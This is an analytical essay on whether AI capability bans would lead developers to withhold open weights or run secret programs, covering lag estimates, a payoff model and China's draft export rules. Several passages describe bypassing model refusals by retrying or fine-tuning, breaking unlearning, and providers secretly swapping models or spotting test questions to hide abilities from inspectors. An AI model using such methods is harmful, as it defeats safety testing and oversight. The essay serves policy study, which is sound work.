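# Whether Bans on AI Capabilities Would Push Development from Open Release to Closed Programs

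## What counts as a capability ban, an open release and a closed program?

A capability ban, or capability prohibition, is a rule that forbids an artificial intelligence (AI) system from being able to do something, whether or not the system ever does it. Campaigners and policy experts have proposed such bans for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or hacking without human help. The proposals bear on an older dispute over how developers should release AI models. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model does, so anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

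Anyone can test a published model for a forbidden ability, while a developer that keeps its weights private has much more control over who tests its model and for what. A capability ban may therefore be easiest to enforce against developers who publish, and some of them may respond by publishing less. How likely that is depends on what the ban forbids and what happens to models whose weights stay private.

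### Capability, behavior and use

For example, a model capable of a cyberattack on infrastructure might be given access to one machine in a power company's network, then find the weaknesses, move from machine to machine and shut down the control systems with no further human help. A ban on use would forbid people from directing a model to do this. A ban on behavior would forbid the model from doing it, and a developer could comply by training the model to refuse or by blocking the requests. A capability ban would forbid the model from having the skill at all. A model that always refuses, but would succeed if it tried, complies with the ban on behavior but violates the capability ban.

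This matters because refusals are easy to get around. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model sometimes refused. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the testers got past these refusals by trying again a few times. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who hold the weights can switch off any filter that ships with the model. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing. Once weights are published, a rule about behavior therefore gives little protection unless the model also lacks the underlying skill.

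A capability ban is hard to apply because someone has to decide when a model counts as "able" to do what is banned. AISI runs what is probably the closest public equivalent of a test for the cyberattack example, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, about a third of the way through, and then stalled. There is no obvious step at which a model becomes "able" to carry out the attack. The simulation also has no active defenders, so even a model that finished all 32 steps might fail against a well-guarded power company. But AISI thinks its setup slightly understates what the open models can do, because the testers did not tune the models for the tasks.

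### Who has asked for such bans

The best-known request is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that The Future Society, an AI policy organization, launched with partners in September 2025 and took to the United Nations General Assembly that month. It asked governments to agree on enforceable limits, or red lines, on AI "applications, capabilities and behaviors". These correspond closely to use, capability and behavior as defined above, so capability bans are one part of its request.

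On December 4, 2025, The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries to a closed session in London to work out what the lines might be. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarizes the discussion, which covered seven areas, including offensive cyber capabilities. The suggestions had notable support among participants but not full consensus, and they mix the three kinds of rule. For example, a prohibition on chatbots encouraging self-harm is a ban on behavior, while a proposal that publicly deployed systems "must not be able to" generate child sexual abuse material is a capability ban.

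No binding international capability ban appears to be in force, though the evidence for this is indirect. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, surveyed the field in July 2025 and found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models and no common safety standards for advanced AI. At the London session five months later, participants were still discussing where thresholds might go. They thought any universal line on runaway capability growth would require the United States and China to coordinate, which they considered hard to achieve. Both accounts describe 2025, so they don't rule out a later agreement.

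### The four acts a ban can forbid

"No model may be able to attack infrastructure unaided" sounds like one rule. It is at least four, because a legislator has to say who breaks it and by doing what:

- **Training or possessing the model.** The developer may not make or keep a model with the ability, even on its own machines.
- **Publishing the weights.** The developer may keep the model and perhaps sell access, but may not let the public download it.
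- **Serving the model to users.** The developer may keep the model for itself, but nobody may offer it as a product.
- **Sending the model abroad.** Domestic use stays legal and transfer across the border does not, which is the approach of China's draft export limits.

The London proposals fall at different points on this list, and I doubt that every participant would have noticed.

 

One proposal would have regulators bar a system with "superhuman persuasion" from public release, but its developer could still keep it and use it in-house. Another, aimed at loss of human control, would set capability thresholds that could stop development entirely. The Future Society also reports an expectation that governments and companies would cite national security to get around the limits. This problem is worst for a ban on possession, because a state may want the banned model for itself.

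### The four states of a model

A model has **open weights** when anyone may download, run and modify its parameters. Open source in the traditional sense also requires the training code and information about the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Casper and colleagues explain that a developer can patch or withdraw a model it serves from its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

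A model is **closed but sold** when outsiders know about it and can pay to use it, but the developer keeps the weights. Customers usually reach it through an API, an interface that passes their requests to the developer's computers. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched on November 16, 2026, is one example. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists its price as $1.50 per million input tokens (word fragments). Developers can also limit who may buy access. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than its sibling Fable 5.2, only to organizations it has verified.

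Developers use other models **only internally**. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Outsiders may still know that such a model exists. A program is **secret** if the people running it hide its existence or purpose from outsiders.

Withholding means keeping weights from the public when the developer could have released them. It moves a model out of the open state, but it does not make the model secret. Nobody outside Alibaba can download Qwen4-Max, yet everybody knows that it exists, and a paying customer can probe it for hacking skill. Models also move the other way. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment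 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint British and American tests of the model. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

Setting the acts against the states shows how much turns on the wording of a ban:

| What the ban forbids | Open weights | Closed but sold | Internal or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or possessing | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Publishing the weights | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
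| Serving to users | Applies to anyone who hosts the model for others | Applies | Applies only if outsiders get access |
| Sending abroad | Applies, since a public download crosses borders | Depends on whether remote access counts as export | Applies only if the model leaves the country |

A developer with a model capable of cyberattacks can obey a ban on publication by selling access to the model, and can obey a ban on providing access to others by using it only in-house. Neither ban gives the developer a legal reason to hide the model's existence. A ban on possession gives it a reason to hide the model, because it can keep the model only by breaking the rule.

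### Who releases what in late 2026

The leading American developers mostly sell closed models. Between November 9 and 18, 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched new flagship models, which TecAdmin lists as closed. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On September 1, Mozilla found that closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks, and open models held the next four.

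A developer's nationality is only a rough guide to whether its models are open, though. Qwen4-Max is Chinese and closed. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, and the French company Mistral has published those of Mistral Large 4.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time by which the best open models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months on average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model then available, found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days between. It then averaged the results. This test favors open models, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled comparisons. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher,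 the lag grew to six months. Choices like this one probably explain much of the disagreement between published figures.

Hacking ability is the more relevant measure for the running example. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on this measure, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, and on the simulated networks it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

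Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, gives a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on October 16. That is toward the top of AISI's range, but the two organizations use different tests, so the gap may not have widened. On November 27, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The nine-month figure is a projection, and the article also presents Epoch AI's cyber result as if it measured general intelligence.

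The latest actual measurement is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, the gap was 177 days. The count rises by one each day until someone releases a better open model (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4), so the gap can appear to narrow after one good release or widen over a quiet month. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported a narrowing gap in the week of the Kimi release.

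All the general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also acknowledges that outside companies hosting the open models may run them badly, which would inflate the gap on private benchmarks. Every estimate also measures the gap from when a closed model becomes public, but Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

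Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI should be considered separately because they compare countries rather than release policies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts it at three to six months and cites an expert who estimates that it could almost double without distillation.

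Half a year seems a fair working estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. If that pattern holds, the first model able to attack infrastructure unaided will be closed, perhaps still used only within the company that developed it, and an open model will follow some months later. A ban on possession would therefore affect closed developers first, if anyone could detect the violation. A ban on publication would not affect those developers and would take effect only when open models caught up.

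## Why might a capability ban make developers withhold weights?

A ban on possession applies to open and closed models alike, but it may still push developers away from open release. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Outsiders can prove a violation more easily when a model's weights are public.
2. Regulators penalize the violations that they can prove.
3. Developers weigh the penalties they expect against what they gain from openness.
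4. A ban therefore leads some developers to withhold weights that they would have published, while keeping the forbidden ability.

The argument requires only that some developers who would publish their weights without a ban would, if a ban applied, rather sell closed access than give up the capability.

### Why violations are easier to prove in open weights

Suppose a regulator forbids any model that can attack infrastructure unaided, and a university lab suspects that a published model can. The lab can download the weights and run the model against a simulated network without asking anyone. If the model refuses, the lab can fine-tune it to remove the refusals and repeat the test. The developer can't block these tests or alter the lab's copy, and a second lab can download the same file to check the result.

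Fine-tuning matters because a model's ordinary answers show only part of what it can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard tests, which only feed a model inputs and read its outputs, give a lower bound on its worst behavior. Testers get closer to the upper bound by modifying the model itself. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, developed the framework with Z.ai, so a leading open-weight developer has endorsed this standard.

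A developer that sells access to a closed model controls most of these steps. It can limit requests, close suspicious accounts, decline to offer fine-tuning, or change the model between tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could secretly serve a different model from the one it advertises, and could spot test questions and treat them differently. The paper is about customers who don't get the model they paid for, but a developer could use the same tricks to hide a dangerous ability from a regulator. If a developer uses a model only in-house, it doesn't need these tricks because outsiders can't send the model any questions.

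Outsiders have few ways to catch such a switch. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. It used two tools for detecting substitutes and concluded that a service could pass both without being genuine. It adds that developers may fine-tune their official models without disclosing it. An outsider who catches a closed model doing something forbidden may therefore be unable to reproduce the result a week later.

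Governments would face similar problems with each other's models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three: making sure inspectors have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. Publishing the weights largely solves the first two, since everyone has the same file and the developer has nothing left to protect. Poor tests are a problem for both open and closed models.

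The **detection gap** is the difference between the chance of finding a violation in an open release and the chance of finding one in a closed program. These sources give good reasons to think the gap is large, but none measures it, and in some cases it could be small or reversed.

One such case is a closed model that the developer lets customers fine-tune. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undermined the safety training of the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's interface, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. An investigator could use the same method to find out what a closed model does once it stops refusing, as long as the developer offers fine-tuning.

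Scrutiny also depends on a model's popularity. By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and probably few of them have had a serious security test. A closed model with millions of customers may well get more scrutiny than an obscure open one. This exception probably matters little for the most capable open models, which government institutes test soon after release. It matters more for the modified versions that other people publish. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

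In practice, only people at well-equipped universities, companies and government institutes could prove that one of the largest open models violates a ban. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

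Abilities that appear only with later tools are harder to classify. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack. Suppose someone later writes software that helps the model plan and keep notes, and it finishes all 32 steps. The weights haven't changed, but the model now has the banned ability, and the developer can't recall the copies. The developer of a closed model could block the new software or retire the model. Publishing weights therefore exposes a developer to every test that anyone invents later, which widens the detection gap over time. Whether the developer has broken the law depends on how the ban treats tools that other people add.

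A stricter standard for open models could also lead developers to withhold weights. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because users can fine-tune it and the developer can't monitor them. If a regulator adopted this reasoning, a model could be legal to sell through an API but illegal to release openly. Its developer would then have a reason to withhold the weights even if the regulator detected every violation.

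### Do penalties follow proof?

A regulator doesn't always need proof of the forbidden ability. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a government could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. A developer of a closed model would then gain much less by keeping testers out. However, this works only against developers that inspectors know about, because inspectors can't ask to inspect a hidden data center.

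Proof also doesn't guarantee a penalty. A British lab could show that a Chinese open model has a forbidden ability, but it couldn't fine the developer. Penalizing the developer would take a Chinese regulator, or a treaty that gave other countries some means of pressure. The experts who met in London in December 2025 already expected governments to claim national security exceptions. If governments ignore proven violations, open developers risk nothing from the detection gap except perhaps some embarrassment, and the argument that it would make them withhold weights fails.

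Proof of a violation is therefore most likely to lead to a penalty under a domestic law that applies to well-known companies. Under an international agreement, a penalty depends on whether governments are willing to punish their own developers.

### What developers gain from openness

Openness has commercial value, and developers already adjust how open they are to suit their business. Publishing weights lets other companies adapt a model more cheaply, which encourages them to use it, but it can also make it easier for them to move to a competitor later. In Xu and colleagues' formal model of this trade-off, the most profitable level of openness first falls and then rises as customers gain more experience that is useful only with the developer's own models. So openness could be worth a lot to one developer and little to another, or its value to the same developer could change over a few years.

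Some companies profit by combining open releases with paid services. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers for hosting them, while OpenAI has published smaller models called gpt-oss and kept its flagships closed. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. No binding international capability ban appears to have been in force at the time. So if a developer closes its models after a ban, the ban isn't necessarily the reason.

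*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the most capable models tend to be closed in any case. The paper studies a developer that chooses how open to make its model and a second company that adapts the model for a particular use. Without regulation, the developer of a strong model generally prefers to keep it closed because it can earn enough from subscriptions and licenses without outside improvements. Developers of weaker models gain more from partial openness.

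Qiu and colleagues then add a penalty for models that fall short of a required level of openness. If the penalty is too small relative to the cost of openness, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If both the penalty and the required openness are very high, the developer withdraws from the market. This rule is nearly the reverse of a capability ban, since it penalizes closed models and the regulator always detects them. The result still helps because it implies that a capability ban would push developers of strong models toward withholding weights, which many of them already favor.

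A company that already keeps its best models closed has no weights left to withhold, which reduces the number of developers whose behavior a ban could change. Open developers are most likely to switch if their models are approaching the forbidden ability and they could earn nearly as much by selling access. Developers with other reasons for publishing, such as supporting research or spreading control over AI, would accept larger penalties before switching.

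### A worked example

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a developer has a model with a forbidden ability. Publishing the weights is worth 30 to the developer, and selling closed access is worth 20. The penalty for a violation is 20. The chance of detection is 0.9 for publishing and 0.3 for selling closed access, so the detection gap is 0.6. The developer chooses the option with the best average result.

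Without a ban, the developer publishes the weights, because publishing yields 30 and withholding yields 20. With a ban on possession, publishing yields 30 − (0.9 × 20) = 12, withholding yields 20 − (0.3 × 20) = 14, and abandoning the model yields 0. The developer therefore withholds the weights, and the model still exists with its ability intact.

The developer could also remove the ability and publish the rest of the model. If removal lowers the developer's payoff by *s*, the payoff is 30 − *s*, which beats withholding when *s* is below 16. The reduction accounts for the technical work and any loss in the model's usefulness.

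Raising the penalty to 40 lowers the payoff from publishing with the ability to −6, which is worse than abandoning the model. Withholding still yields 8. Removing the ability beats withholding whenever *s* is below 22, so the heavier penalty makes the developer more willing to pay for removal. If removal costs more than that, the developer withholds the weights.

A fifth option is to hide the model. Suppose secret in-house use is worth 12 and the chance of detection is 0.05. With a penalty of 20, hiding yields 11, which is less than the 14 from selling closed access. With a penalty of 40, hiding yields 10 and selling closed access yields 8. Above a penalty of 32, the developer does better to stop selling access to a model that outsiders know about and use it in secret, unless it can remove the ability for less than about 20.

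| Response | No ban | Possession ban, penalty 20 | Possession ban, penalty 40 | Possession ban, penalty 40, detection 0.9 for open and sold models | Publication ban, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violate openly by publishing | 30 | 12 | −6 | −6 | 12 |
| Withhold weights and sell access | 20 | 14 | 8 | −16 | 20 |
| Hide the model | 12 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Remove the ability and publish | 30 − *s* | 30 − *s* | 30 − *s* | 30 − *s* | 30 − *s* |
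| Abandon the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If inspectors detect closed sales as often as open releases, and the penalty is 40, a developer does better by abandoning the model than by publishing it or selling access to it. But hiding it still yields 10. Inspectors would need at least a 30% chance of finding the hidden model to make abandoning it the better choice. Better inspection of known companies could drive some development into secret programs if inspectors remain poor at finding those programs.

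If we leave hiding aside, a ban can stop rewarding withholding even when inspectors catch closed violations less often than open ones. Withholding beats open violation when the penalty multiplied by the gap between the two detection rates exceeds the value lost by closing the model. In this example that value is 10, so the penalty must be above about 17. Withholding must also beat abandonment, which requires the penalty multiplied by the closed detection rate to be below 20. Once inspectors catch at least 60% of closed violations, which is two-thirds of the rate for open ones, no penalty satisfies both conditions.

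If the ban covers only publication, the developer can still earn the full 20 by selling closed access, so it withholds the weights. It also has less reason to remove the ability, since removal is worthwhile only if it costs less than 10.

All of this depends heavily on how much a developer loses by removing an ability, which varies by ability and by timing. Tse and colleagues report that filtering hazardous material out of the training data is among the most durable methods, and that in recent studies it didn't hurt performance on unrelated tasks. But filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that discovers the ability afterward may have to pay to train the model again. Developers probably lose more by removing hacking skill than by removing specialist knowledge of pathogens, because hacking overlaps with ordinary programming.

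Cheaper methods applied after training often fail. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading "unlearning" techniques, which try to make a model forget, by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A developer can therefore pay for removal and still risk a penalty. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that someone restores the ability and proves a violation. With a penalty of 40, the risk costs the developer 8 on average, and the most it would pay for removal instead of selling closed access falls from 22 to 14. A heavy penalty therefore gives developers less incentive to remove the ability when removal is unreliable.

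### Penalties and the cost of avoiding detection

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary law enforcement, where people who break a rule spend money to avoid getting caught. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found that because of this spending, the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one.

Friehe and Miceli (2016), in *On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates*, set out a version of the model. An offender chooses an amount of avoidance, *x*, to minimize the total expected cost:

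*p*(*x*) × penalty + *x*

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of detection, which falls as *x* rises. The offender keeps spending on avoidance until one more dollar saves only one dollar in expected penalties. For a given level of enforcement, a larger penalty makes it worth spending more on avoidance, a result Friehe and Miceli credit to Malik.

Withholding weights fits this model fairly well. In the worked example, a developer who withholds weights loses 10 by giving up openness but lowers the chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.3. With a penalty of 20, the total expected loss is 16, compared with 18 for publishing.

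A larger penalty can increase avoidance without increasing violations. If enforcement effort stays the same, the larger penalty still leaves violators worse off, so some potential offenders decide not to break the rule. In Friehe and Miceli's model, violations can rise with the penalty only if the authority also reduces its enforcement effort. A government would take this risk if it passed a capability ban with heavy penalties and then cut the inspection budget.

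*Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* (Langlais, 2008) extends Malik's analysis and finds that tougher policies can reduce arrests even while offenders commit more crimes. A fall in proven violations after a capability ban would therefore be weak evidence that developers were complying.

Price-fixing cartels offer a rough parallel. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) mention a claim that firms hid their meetings more elaborately as European and American authorities stepped up enforcement. This is weak evidence, but AI developers would find hiding easier than cartels do. Keeping weights private is normal business practice, so a developer that does it to avoid detection looks much like one that does it to protect its profits.

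### How states differ from companies

A government can order a developer to close its models even when the developer would rather publish and risk the penalty. It can also absorb penalties that would ruin a company. And it may value secrecy even without a ban, because rivals can't easily prepare for a cyber weapon they don't know about.

Suppose secrecy adds 10 to the value of a hidden model in the worked example. With a penalty of 20, hiding then yields 21, compared with 14 from selling closed access. Removal would have to cost less than 9 to yield more than hiding. Some states would probably hide such a model even without a ban, so the ban would not be the cause of every secret program. But a ban on possession gives them another reason for secrecy and makes publishing less attractive.

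Scher and Thiergart expect that if an international agreement prohibited large training runs, attempts to evade it would probably be covert. For instance, a state might spread the training across many small data centers. They assume well-resourced states trying to evade the rules, so their analysis is more informative about how determined violators would behave than about how many there would be.

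A state also gains less from abandoning a capability if it can't prove that it has done so. *The Closing Window* argues that once other states know a model exists, it could be infeasible to show them that every copy is gone. A state that deletes a dangerous model may therefore lose the capability and still face suspicion and pressure. This makes it more tempting to keep the model or, if nobody else knows about it yet, to keep it secret. A state that stops before training the model has no copies to account for, though it may still have trouble proving that it stopped.

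### Does restriction move activity out of sight?

Gomes argues more broadly that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to less visible sources, such as unapproved tools and foreign providers. Relevant evidence includes a network, broken up by US authorities, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In addition, in a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organizations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

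The smuggling case shows that some buyers will break the law to get computing power, which a secret AI program would need. It doesn't show how many other buyers the export controls deterred. The survey makes it plausible that many employees ignore workplace bans, but the figure includes cases that were only suspected, and there is no comparison with organizations that allow the tools.

Both cases concern people who want access to something, while the argument about capability bans concerns developers deciding whether to publish weights. Gomes's evidence is therefore more relevant to what users do after developers withhold weights. Some users may move to other models or providers that are harder to monitor.

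Gomes also accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities. Gomes argues more narrowly that displacement may cancel some of the benefit if users have no supervised alternative, such as subsidized access to monitored cloud services. A developer that withholds its weights but sells affordable access to the model comes close to providing that alternative, whereas one that hides the model provides none.

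## How have recent AI restrictions changed what developers release?

Nobody can yet observe how developers respond to an international capability ban, so the closest evidence comes from national rules that make it harder to publish a model, sell access to it or send it abroad. China proposed the most detailed of these rules in October 2026, and several Chinese developers released major models over the next few weeks. Two American measures, from January 2025 and June 2026, put the burden on closed models instead.

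### What China's draft would restrict

China's Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. On October 16, 2026, it and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of which concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would prohibit the export of six of these and require a license for the other 17.

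All of the AI entries restrict transferring technology out of China. A Chinese company could still train any of the listed models, keep it and sell it at home.

The entry that matters most for open release covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. ChinaTalk (2026) goes through the three tests that would bring a model under it. Meeting any one of them is enough:

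- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on at least one of several measures.

No Chinese model released by October 20 appears to meet the compute test. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The ministries probably took that threshold from American rules, since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it and California's SB 53 does too.

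The size test catches more models because of how Chinese developers build them. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network is active at any moment. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, for example, has 285 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The computing power needed for training depends on the active parameters, and a common approximation is:

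operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B appears from its name to have 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the formula gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would then be far below the compute threshold but well above the size threshold.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models since mid-2024 that meet the size threshold: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the world's largest open model when Moonshot released it in July, according to 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). DeepSeek and Z.ai have so far stayed under the threshold, but ChinaTalk expects their next models to cross it. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI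 export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

ChinaTalk also expects that some developers could try to keep their models just under 2 trillion parameters. This would let them avoid the license requirement without removing any dangerous ability.

The ranking test is the vaguest. The measures include overall performance, specialized abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and the ministries haven't chosen an organization to do the ranking. ChinaTalk notes that existing rankings often disagree, and that counting usage could bring in fairly weak but popular models. Because safety is one of the measures, a model could also fall under the rule for being among the ten safest in the world. The test applies at the time of export, so a developer could wait to publish until enough other models rank above its own, which would delay open releases without ending them.

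Accounts of the draft differ on whether the size test applies only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times reports that it does, but the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal list the data test and the size test separately. The law firms are probably right, since they go through the draft entry by entry. If a model had to meet both tests, the rule would cover far fewer models.

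The data test could also affect open release. A model trained on important data would fall under the license requirement even if the data never left China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1% important data, if the developer takes safety measures and the model doesn't reproduce that data, among other conditions. A developer that publishes weights can't stop outsiders from trying to extract training data, but one that sells access can at least block suspicious requests. So a developer that isn't sure what is in its training data has some reason to prefer closed access.

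### How the draft treats open and closed release

A developer whose large model is covered by these tests would face very different burdens depending on how it reached foreign users. The Commerce Ministry answered questions about this when it published the draft, and IT之家 reprinted the answers in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
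|---|---|
| Through the developer's API, app or online service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As weights that were already public | Outside the controls |
| As newly published weights | License, with automatic approval proposed |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | License, with automatic approval possible |
| On servers that a foreign customer or cloud company controls | License |

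The ministry says automatic approval would let a company export almost as soon as it filed an application. If it works this way, the draft gives developers only a weak reason to prefer closed access to publication. Publishing would require an application that selling access through an API would not, but officials have promised to approve it.

The draft places the heaviest burden on developers that send private weights to a particular foreign customer. A Chinese company might want an American cloud provider to host its model; Z.ai already offers models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times. The company would need an ordinary license to send the weights privately. If it published them instead, it would get automatic approval and the provider could download them, so the draft favors open release for this kind of business.

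All of this depends on whether approval is in fact automatic. Akin notes that the ministry hasn't released all the details of the simplified procedures, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat them as existing exemptions. If officials could refuse approval for a model they considered dangerous, publishing would become riskier than offering API access, which would remain free of controls. Developers of the most capable models would then have a much stronger reason to withhold their weights.

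### The ban on exporting attack tools

Another entry in the draft comes closer to a capability ban. It would prohibit exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defense systems or core government systems. AI tools that help people find software vulnerabilities would need only a license. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these tools have both defensive and offensive uses.

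Automatic approval applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer couldn't use it to publish a prohibited attack tool. The ministry's statement about API access also mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a developer could sell foreigners access to a prohibited tool that stayed on servers in China.

It is also unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that happened to be good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest the classification may depend on whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for sensitive targets. If so, the ban would cover a dedicated malware generator but not a general model with the same skill. If the skill alone is enough, a developer whose model could attack infrastructure unaided would have to remove the ability or keep the weights private. The entry is a useful test of how developers respond to capability bans only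 if it covers general models in this way.

Lawyers have compared the draft to capability controls, though they use the term in a slightly different sense. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) uses it for rules that separate an underlying technology, such as a model's weights, from the services a company builds on it. Such a rule controls who holds the technology but lets its owner keep it and all of its abilities.

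The draft would exempt technology already in the public domain, and Akin reads this exemption as covering every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. On that reading, the export ban would not apply to an attack tool that a company published before the new catalogue took effect. ChinaTalk thinks the same incentive could lead developers of large models to rush out releases before the rules become final. In the short run, the draft could therefore lead to more open releases. The exemption seems perverse for attack tools, but officials could do little about copies already downloaded abroad.

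### What is already in force

The changes to the catalogue don't appear to have taken effect. Public consultation closed on November 15. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon, is dated December 1 and still describes the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, treats the changes as a proposal, but it describes the consultation in the present tense, so it may predate November 15. Neither article completely rules out a very recent adoption.

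Since October 16, however, companies have had to register exports of any of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry before making them. The requirement covers sales to foreign owners, licenses for use abroad and cases in which a foreign company takes control of the technology's Chinese owner. Companies must decide for themselves whether a planned export is covered, and they must also register exports they had started but not finished.

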